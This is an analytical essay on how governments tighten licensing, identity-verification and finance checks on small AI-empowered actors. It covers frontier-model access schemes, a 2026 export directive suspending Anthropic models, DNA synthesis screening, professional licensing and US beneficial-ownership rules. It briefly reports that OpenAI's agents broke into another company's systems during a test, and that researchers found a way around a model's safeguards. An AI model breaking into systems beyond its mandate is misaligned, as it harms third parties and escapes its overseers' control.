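# Political will and state capacity to tighten licensing, identity and finance gates against AI-empowered actors

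## What the gates are, who has to pass them, and what tightening means

Governments have long controlled risky or valuable activities by controlling who may begin them. A doctor needs a licence before seeing patients, a bank must identify a customer before opening an account, and a company does not legally exist until a registrar records it. Many of these checks date from a time when doing anything on a large scale took an organisation, with employees, premises and records that officials could inspect. With good AI software, one person can now produce the code, contracts and marketing that used to take a whole department. But the software does not provide a licence, a legal identity or a bank account, so people still have to apply for those and can be refused.

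That gives governments a way to constrain people they might otherwise struggle to notice. Governments may tighten the gates because small groups can now do more damage, or loosen them because a rival state with fewer checks might attract the business.

### Gates and gatekeepers

A *gate* is a point where an actor must meet a condition set by a public rule before getting a service, a status or a permission. The *gatekeeper*, which applies the condition, may be a public office, such as a company registry, but is often a private firm acting under a legal duty, such as a bank or a cloud provider.

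The theory goes back to Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), which asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that was mainly someone else's but that they could have prevented. Its examples include accountants and lawyers with fraudulent clients. *The New Gatekeepers*, a later article in the Virginia Law Review, quotes Kraakman as saying that such people "prevent misconduct by withholding support", and it traces the idea from auditors to some of the largest American companies. Federal agencies have made Facebook monitor the privacy safeguards of app developers, for instance, and Citibank audit call centres for deceptive sales practices. An auditor is a rather weak gatekeeper, because the client pays the fee and can take its business elsewhere. A firm that controls access to a whole market is a strong one, because its main sanction, refusing to deal with the other side, can be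 ruinous. A bank has much the same power when it turns away a depositor.

Gates apply before an act, whereas liability applies after it. Gilson (1990), writing about lawyers as a check on strategic litigation, distinguished direct enforcement after the act from indirect enforcement before it, through a gatekeeper. The difference matters a good deal for small actors, because a lawsuit needs a harm that has already happened, a defendant the court can find, and usually a defendant with money. A gate can work without any of these, but everyone has to pass it, including the great majority who mean no harm.

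A gate differs from a ban because anyone who meets its condition can pass. A condition that nobody can meet in practice is effectively a ban. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2011) describes a related way of enforcing law without physical force, which is to deny the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation. Outcasting responds to disobedience, though, while a gate applies before anyone has disobeyed.

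Gates control who may use an AI model, whereas safeguards inside the model limit what it does, for example by training it to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack. Developers can relax one while tightening the other. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model variant for defensive security work that is more permissive for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the sensitive capabilities. Counting only the stricter identity checks would therefore miss any loosening of safeguards that came with them.

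Each gate involves two separate decisions, one establishing who a person is and the other whether to give them permission. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (Kurz, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller at the border of an imaginary country where nobody lies. The officer immediately believes her about who she is but may still refuse her entry. Either decision can become stricter without the other.

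### Who has to pass them

An *AI-empowered actor* is a person or small group that uses AI to do what formerly required a large organisation. AI agents make this possible. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes them as systems that take a general instruction, then form and carry out complex plans, which can include transactions with other parties. One instruction it quotes is to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Somebody who gives an agent that instruction and owns the proceeds is an AI-empowered actor if the agent can do the job. The term is neutral and applies equally to a two-person drug company, a dissident newspaper and a fraud ring.

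It does not fit an AI agent that acts for nobody. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) separate two problems of identity. "Thin" identity means tying each AI action to a human principal, the person the AI acts for. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart as actors in their own right, so that courts could penalize the agent itself. They think the law will need both, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. Gates on people and small groups depend mainly on the thin kind, because there is a human whom the gatekeeper can question and refuse if it can identify them.

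According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), customers have already begun to send their own agents to open accounts and make claims, and the organisations that deal with these agents cannot tell who the customer is, whether the customer authorised the agent, or whether it is still the agent the customer set up. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a "Know Your Agent" check, in which a firm would establish who operates an agent, which legal person is ultimately behind it, what it can do and how much it may spend. Both works propose designs rather than describe duties that gatekeepers now have.

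The companies that build *frontier models* (the most capable AI models at a given time) are not AI-empowered actors either, because they are large organisations. Much of what people call AI regulation is about these companies. A rule that makes a developer test its models or publish a safety plan affects small users only indirectly, through changes in how the developer treats its customers. It may check their identities, for example, or close their accounts. Even this indirect effect mostly disappears after the release of an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer has no account to close.

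### Three people and five gates

Suppose three people in the United States want to design and sell an industrial enzyme. They have savings, no employees, no government grant, and AI agents that handle the science, the software and the paperwork. They need to pass five checks.

First they register a company, say in Delaware. The registrar checks that the filing is in order. The agents can draft every document in it, but they cannot sit on the board because, as Arbel and colleagues note, Delaware law requires directors to be natural persons. The three meet that requirement, so they get through easily. The registrar does not need to know who owns the company, and the federal government no longer requires American companies to report their owners.

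The bank is a harder gate to pass. *Know your customer* (KYC) is the duty of a business to establish and record who its customer is before serving it. A bank learns little from a company's name on a register, so it also looks for the *beneficial owner*, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company. Under the international standard that Kurz describes, a bank may rely on a third party for certain checks, but it remains responsible for them. An AI agent can fill in the application, but it cannot give the three founders a verifiable identity, and if it applies without them, the bank has to work out whose agent it is.

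Next the three rent computing power from a cloud provider. They must have a working means of payment and accept the provider's terms, and the provider may ask for more if a new customer wants many advanced chips. These checks are fully a gate only where a public rule requires them, and are otherwise ordinary commercial caution. AI cannot create the chips or the money, and the agents cannot run without them.

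The fourth gate is access to a frontier model, which the developer controls. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask for a government photo ID and a live selfie for certain uses. The ID must be the physical document, not a scan, screenshot or digital ID. Somebody who verifies on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, so the fourth gate relies on the first. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched a separate scheme for security researchers, which grades access by how much OpenAI knows about the user. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, ordinary users get standard safeguards, verified defenders get more precise ones, and a small group doing specialised work such as authorised penetration testing gets the most permissive model in return for stronger verification. Individual members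 go through a government ID check and KYC checks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that they have also needed a passkey on a physical device since 1 September 2026. Those who decline keep ordinary access.

These are borderline gates. They look just like a bank's checks, but the companies chose most of the conditions themselves and can drop them.

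Last, the founders order synthetic DNA. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening these orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-sciences funding must buy only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA strand) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST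 has verified.

At this step, an AI agent can design a sequence, but someone still has to make the molecule. Yet the policy does not apply to our three founders, because they have no federal grant. Their supplier may well screen them anyway, particularly if it also sells to universities, though nothing obliges it to.

### Four ways to be strict

Tightening a gate means increasing one or more of four things: its coverage, the proof it requires, the penalty for evading it, and the effort spent enforcing it. Loosening is the reverse. The DNA policy shows that the four can change independently.

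*Coverage* is the range of people and transactions that have to pass. The founders and all other privately funded buyers fall outside it. The benchtop machines that laboratories already own do too, a gap that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy. Partial coverage is weaker than it sounds when a buyer who is refused can try another supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa want more than 80% of DNA and benchtop-device companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If four out of five suppliers refused, a patient buyer could still try the fifth. They seem aware of this, since they also want enough secrecy about suppliers' practices that a bad actor cannot easily find the weak one.

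*Proof* is the evidence a gatekeeper must see before opening the gate. A supplier's signed statement that it screens its orders is weak proof. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued that reliance on such statements under the Biden administration had left dangerous gaps, and called for tests of real performance in place of "paper compliance". The November policy moves toward such tests by having NIST send trial orders to see whether suppliers and their software catch them. Monrad and colleagues set a separate target, that 90% of suppliers should spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

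A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties have almost no effect on someone who never wanted a grant.

*Enforcement effort* is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it does not appear in the text of a rule. Somebody has to check the gatekeepers, who have their own interests. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, a study of immigration enforcement, describes a "monitoring paradox" in which the skills that make private firms useful as gatekeepers also help them evade oversight. Eckstein and Shapira (2024) suspect a similar problem with the outside experts whom companies hire to vouch for their compliance. High expectations of their work bring these experts business, and lenient checking keeps their clients happy, so both sides may benefit when the checks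 fall short of expectations.

Increasing all four is not always better. Kurz argues that demanding the strongest proof from every applicant collects unnecessary data, excludes people who cannot meet a standard they never needed to meet, and burdens every ordinary transaction with checks meant for the rarest dangerous ones. Monrad and colleagues list cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among their conditions for success.

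### Stricter on paper, weaker in practice

American rules on synthetic DNA before November 2026 show how much a written rule can differ from the gate in practice. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a screening framework. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding had to buy their synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. The requirement began on 26 April 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

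An executive order issued nine days later was, read on its own, a tightening, because it sought to increase both proof of screening and penalties. It directed OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, in a passage that Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* reproduces. It also called for enforcement mechanisms, as the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* noted.

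The 90 days ran out in August 2025 without a new framework, and Legis1 reported that there was still none in July 2026. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) concluded that the order had cancelled the existing requirements and left it uncertain what would follow. The replacement arrived 15 months late and takes full effect only in October 2027. For a year and a half, the government had a weaker gate in place than before, even though it had committed to a stricter one.

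It is hard to say how much weaker the gate became. Suppliers could still screen orders, and responsible ones had done so voluntarily for years, so the lapse in pressure on the others doesn't show that dangerous orders went through. The new policy could repeat the pattern in a milder form, since NIST's duties under it depend on available funding. According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but told Science that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and that the money was uncertain.

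The founders cannot tell from the rulebook alone how hard their five checks will be. That also depends on whether governments are willing to tighten the gates and keep them tight when opponents push back, and whether they have the people, information and powers to enforce their rules. It also matters who benefits from tighter gates. A passport check that stops a fraudster is a bigger nuisance to three newcomers than to a company with a compliance department, and it leaves a record of who is doing what that a government may later want to read.

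## Licensing: AI models, gene synthesis and the professions

A licence is permission that someone must obtain before starting an activity. Starting without it breaks the law, even if it harms nobody. People often use the word for weaker rules too. One difference is what an applicant may do if the authority never replies. An applicant for a licence has to wait. Under *registration*, she may begin once she has filed her details, because the authority records who she is without deciding anything about her. *Disclosure* rules let her begin without asking anyone, provided she publishes or reports certain facts. *Voluntary testing* lets her choose whether to invite officials to examine her product.

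American AI developers met all four in 2026. The three founders of the enzyme business would notice most of these rules only indirectly, when a model they rely on disappears or comes back with new conditions. But DNA screening and professional licences affect small groups directly.

### Ten days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to produce a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations and a voluntary framework for the models' developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer that joined the framework would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners,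 and would choose those partners together with the government.

The testing is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press found the same disclaimer in both the May draft and the final order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short.

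The disclaimer limits only what that one section authorises, though. The order's closing provisions expressly preserve the powers that agencies hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such a power ten days later.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The two products share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few vetted security partners. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic would now need a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model, with financial and civil penalties for non-compliance. The rule covered all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend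 access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that this included its own foreign employees.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. As a result, a licence requirement aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too.

Two weeks later, in a second letter dated 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), organisations named in an annex no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

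On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 more slowly, bringing it back to a set of American organisations while still coordinating with the government about access for its other domestic and international partners.

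For a small security firm that wanted Mythos 5, the annex was worse than an ordinary licence, which has conditions an applicant can read and try to meet. The annex was a list of names with no published criteria for joining, so a firm that was not on it could not tell what it had to do to be added.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) telling one company that it now needs a licence for some export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes these letters as a fairly regular tool. Commerce has often sent them to exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually about specific buyers in China, but it had never used one to close off a product to all foreigners.

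According to the law firm Mayer Brown's client briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

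This works only if an AI model is a controlled technology, and treating it as one was already new. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but not access to a model as a product, and the Trump administration had since abandoned the rule.

The harder step is to show that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and Mayer Brown notes that they are still on the BIS website. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code.

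Commerce could reply that access may give away the technology piece by piece, because a rival laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review argues that existing rules weaken this reply. When a company shows a foreigner in the United States a program in its machine-readable form, the regulations do not treat that as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing ordinary software an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to an AI model one. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested avoiding the problem by treating individual answers as controlled technology when they contain what somebody needs to build a controlled item. But the letter named the models, not their answers, and did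 not identify any such item.

The provision on military intelligence fits badly too, since it concerns particular countries, whereas the letter kept out Canadians as well as Russians.

In a letter on 18 June, members of the House also asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

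Before the directive, a commentary in Just Security had argued that the courts would immediately block any attempt at mandatory permits without a plausible basis in statute. Anthropic complied the same evening and negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A doubtful legal theory can be quite effective when the company affected would rather have its product back than win in court.

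### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. In over 99% of cases, it blocks the technique that Amazon reported. Legitimate users got the model back, but the classifier flags more of their harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The company also made four broader commitments. Before it broadly releases any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. It will quickly notify the government about significant jailbreaks (techniques that bypass a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and testing, and work with the rest of the industry on a shared voluntary standard. Anthropic was already doing some of this,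 having worked with government testers for nearly two years.

These are promises by one company rather than published licence conditions. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned only a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" and did not elaborate, so other developers cannot tell what they would have to do to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic objected to the process more than to the principle. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with transparent and fair procedures.

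### The August framework

By this time the government was also involved in OpenAI's releases. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. On 18 July, Constantin's (2026) *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

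The framework the June order called for was ready in early August, but the White House did not publish it. Outsiders know its contents from people who attended meetings about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not make clear what counts as either. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration would review the model, with no single office in charge.

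Even the companies that took part have trouble consulting the rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the White House had shown them the final document at a meeting but had not let them scan or photograph it, so they were essentially working from memory. According to one source, its definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies that they know when they are making one. The document also had no process for reporting incidents publicly. It was still unreleased in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to a Lawfare article.

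The framework exempts open models entirely, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported. According to Axios, the text adds that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The exemption does not seem to be limited to American models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer argued that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, because it relies on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. He said the administration was still separately negotiating restrictions on the use of Chinese models.

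This exemption may matter more for small groups than anything else in the framework, because a group that cannot get a closed model during a review can download an open one instead. The best open models may be somewhat less capable, so the review still delays access to the strongest systems, but it does little to limit what groups can already do with an open model.

### Licensing in all but name

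Critics from different political camps say that all this amounts to licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argued that the steps together create a licensing regime, though no single one does, because the government now sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when companies may release a model. Conner, who wrote that article, used the same label in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in Lawfare, so the two pieces represent one opinion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the June order as a de facto involuntary regime of licensing or preapproval and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described a similar shift and warned that it could slow American innovation.

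Their best evidence is what officials have said about refusing to take part. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting the spread of a model, and that developers who might skip the path in the order are now aware of it. Kessler is in charge of export controls, so his answer suggests that the scheme is not very voluntary.

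However, a developer of a closed model can still release it without asking permission, and no general law makes that an offence. The only precedents are one formal order, which lasted 18 days, and one request to OpenAI. OpenAI has since released Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, so the process evidently doesn't keep powerful models off the market for long. The threat also depends on a legal theory that many lawyers doubt.

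I think it works as licensing for the few companies Washington watches closely and voluntary testing for everyone else. It also lacks some safeguards that make ordinary licensing tolerable, such as public criteria and a known route of appeal. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that names one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. Nothing like that has been reported, but it would be hard to notice under an unpublished framework.

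### What legislatures have enacted and proposed

The state laws are public and binding, but none of them requires developers to hold a licence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

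New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks, but developers get only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has already opened registration for large developers, so the act involves registration as well as disclosure.

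Illinois went a little further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and also starts in 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits set a higher standard of proof than California's law, under which developers mostly describe their own precautions, but developers still don't need permission to release a model.

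The three founders are far below all these thresholds. Axios reported in September that existing state laws also do not cover incidents like the one in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

Real licensing of AI models exists only in bills. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared three proposals in Congress at the start of December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

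Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence in the strict sense, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and its power to block a model is more like a stop order, since a release stays lawful until the government intervenes. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

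A statute of this kind could give developers the published rules and the right to go to court that they lacked in June. It could also make permanent a power that the administration has so far used only briefly. The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to attach mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

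### Synthetic DNA

Certification under the policy of 5 November 2026 works like a licence for suppliers that sell to federal grantees. It does not cover sales to private buyers such as the three founders, because the government made it a condition of federal funding, not of selling DNA.

Changing that would take an act of Congress. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department write screening rules for sellers regardless of who their customers are. The founders would then have to pass the same check as a university laboratory.

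The British government started with guidance. In October 2024 it asked gene synthesis suppliers to check both the sequence and the customer, and asked buyers to use suppliers that do. The guidance created no legal duty, so a supplier that ignores it risks at most losing some business from careful customers.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act that would legally require companies selling risky biotechnology products, including certain synthetic DNA, to vet their customers and orders. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

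As written, the European proposal has wider coverage, since it applies regardless of who funds the research. The American policy is better at verifying compliance because it includes trial orders by NIST. Wide coverage probably does more to stop a determined misuser, while realistic tests do more to make participating sellers reliable. None of the three jurisdictions had both in force by the end of 2025, and the new American policy provides only the tests.

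### Medicine and law

Professional licences are the oldest and strictest of these gates. A person who treats patients or represents clients without one can be prosecuted, even if the work is good. Licences go to people who have passed examinations and whom a board can discipline. An AI service is not a person, so regulators have to decide whether to exempt it, hold a human responsible for it, or bar it.

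Utah agreed to relax its ordinary rules for a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic, a start-up, renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced the trial in January 2026. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the system may not handle controlled drugs or start a patient on a new medicine. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would go much further and let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved it.

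In mental health, by contrast, some states have restricted AI. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids AI to conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Nevada adopted a similar restriction that year, with fines of up to $15,000. California's milder rule, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Outside the United States, China's 2022 rules on online medicine bar AI from standing in for a doctor and from generating prescriptions automatically.

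These bans are easier to apply to a product sold as a therapist than to a general chatbot. Someone who describes a panic attack to a general chatbot may get much the same conversation, but its developer never offered therapy. A two-person start-up that openly calls its product therapy is therefore an easier target than a large developer whose chatbot does the same thing along with many others.

In England, an AI-empowered law firm has obtained a licence on the condition that humans remain responsible for its work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law in 2025. The firm uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, the client has to approve each step, and the system may not suggest case law, which AI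 models are prone to invent.

Under a 1999 Texas statute, software does not practise law if it clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, which in effect replaces a licence with a disclosure rule. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result for one kind of software in 2021. It held that an online contract generator was not providing a legal service because it worked from standard questions instead of examining an individual case. The court's reasoning may not protect a modern AI model, which does respond to the individual case.

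Most American states have no exemption like the Texan one, and their bans on practising law without a licence predate AI. A small company that offers personal legal advice through an AI model in those states takes a real risk. The best-known federal case, against the "robot lawyer" company DoNotPay, did not settle whether such services need a licence, because it concerned unsupported claims about how well the service worked. The Federal Trade Commission finalised an order in 2025 that required the company to pay $193,000.

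### Which way each measure moved

| Measure | Kind of rule | Status in the record | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce order to Anthropic | Licence | In force 12–30 June 2026 | Tighter, then reversed |
| August framework, closed models | Voluntary testing, with pressure to join | Finished but unpublished | Tighter |
| August framework, open models | None | Exempt | Unchanged |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | In force since January 2026 | Tighter |
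| New York RAISE Act | Registration and disclosure | Starts January 2027 | Tighter |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure with audits | Starts 2027, audits from 2028 | Tighter |
| MONITOR Act | Licence | Bill | No change yet |
| FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act | Evaluation and power to block | Bill and discussion draft | No change yet |
| US DNA screening | Certification tied to federal grants | Full effect October 2027 | Tighter after a lapse |
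| UK DNA screening | Voluntary guidance | Published October 2024 | Slightly tighter |
| EU DNA screening | Legal duty on sellers | Proposed December 2025 | No change yet |
| AI therapy in Illinois and Nevada | Ban | Enacted 2025 | Tighter |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Supervised exception to a licence | Trial announced January 2026 | Looser |
| AI law firm in England | Licence with accountable solicitors | Authorised 2025 | Same gate, new kind of entrant |

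Most of the movement is towards stricter rules, but the rules that became law mainly require disclosure and apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. The only true licence for AI models lasted less than three weeks. The administration had promised not to create a licensing system ten days before it imposed the licence, and it later chose not to restrict open models, so the events of June don't show a settled policy of restricting who may use AI.

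Small groups face less consistent rules. They can still download an open model and, with private money, buy DNA from an American supplier that has no legal duty to screen them, but they cannot sell AI therapy in Illinois. Regulators in Utah and England have let small companies do work that used to need a professional at every step, but only where the regulators could limit the task and keep checking the results.

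## Identity and finance checks on companies, accounts and payments

A business that needs no licence still needs a bank account, and to open one it has to show who owns it. In 2025 and 2026 the United States dismantled most of a new federal record that could have helped banks verify that ownership, while Britain and the European Union were asking companies and their owners for more proof.

### How a register and a bank check each other

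A company can own money and sign contracts, but it has no passport, so somebody has to identify the people behind it. A company register can do this when the founders form the company, and a bank does it again when the company applies for an account. If the register records the owners, the bank can compare what the company says with what it told the state. A mismatch suggests someone has lied or made a mistake. Without such a record, the bank has little evidence except the documents the company supplies.

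Banks in Britain and the EU must report to the register when its entry for a customer differs from what they have learned. They also may not treat the register as sufficient proof, because its information also comes from the company.

AI makes it more useful to compare owners across companies. Suppose a fraudster wants an account for each of forty companies. AI agents can write forty business plans and build forty websites, and each application may look sound to the bank that receives it. A register of owners would show the same person behind all forty, unless the fraudster found, paid or invented forty different people. Finding real people who will put their names to a company is still harder than producing the paperwork.

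Criminals were combining fake identities with shell companies before today's AI models existed. The Federal Register's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) describes a Florida man who pleaded guilty in 2021 to working with others to steal $24 million in COVID-19 relief money. They used synthetic identities, which mix real and invented personal details, and shell companies they had set up years earlier for other bank frauds.

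### The American ownership register

That case helped justify the rule implementing the Corporate Transparency Act. Congress had found that people form more than two million corporations and limited liability companies under state law every year. Most states ask for the names of some officers or managers, who may not be the owners. The Act required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it.

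The register was confidential, but law enforcement agencies could search it, and the Act allowed banks to consult it with the customer's consent. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks had hoped the register would help them meet their duty to check customers.

The Act became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the defence bill that contained it. FinCEN issued the main rule in September 2022, and reporting began on 1 January 2024. Companies formed before then had until the start of 2025 to file, and those formed during 2024 had 90 days. About 32 million companies had to file, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The Act exempted 23 kinds of entity, mostly ones that already reported similar information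 to a regulator.

Courts disrupted the timetable just before the main deadline. A federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide in December 2024, and another court issued a second order in January. The Supreme Court suspended the first order on 23 January 2025, but the duty to file returned only on 18 February, when the second court suspended its order, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) recounts.

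The Corporate Transparency Act's reporting requirement had been back in force for less than two weeks when Treasury announced, on 2 March 2025, that it would not enforce the Act against American citizens or domestic companies. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) made that policy an interim rule on 26 March. The rule exempted every company formed in the United States and no longer required foreign companies to name their American owners. Only about 20,000 foreign companies remained covered.

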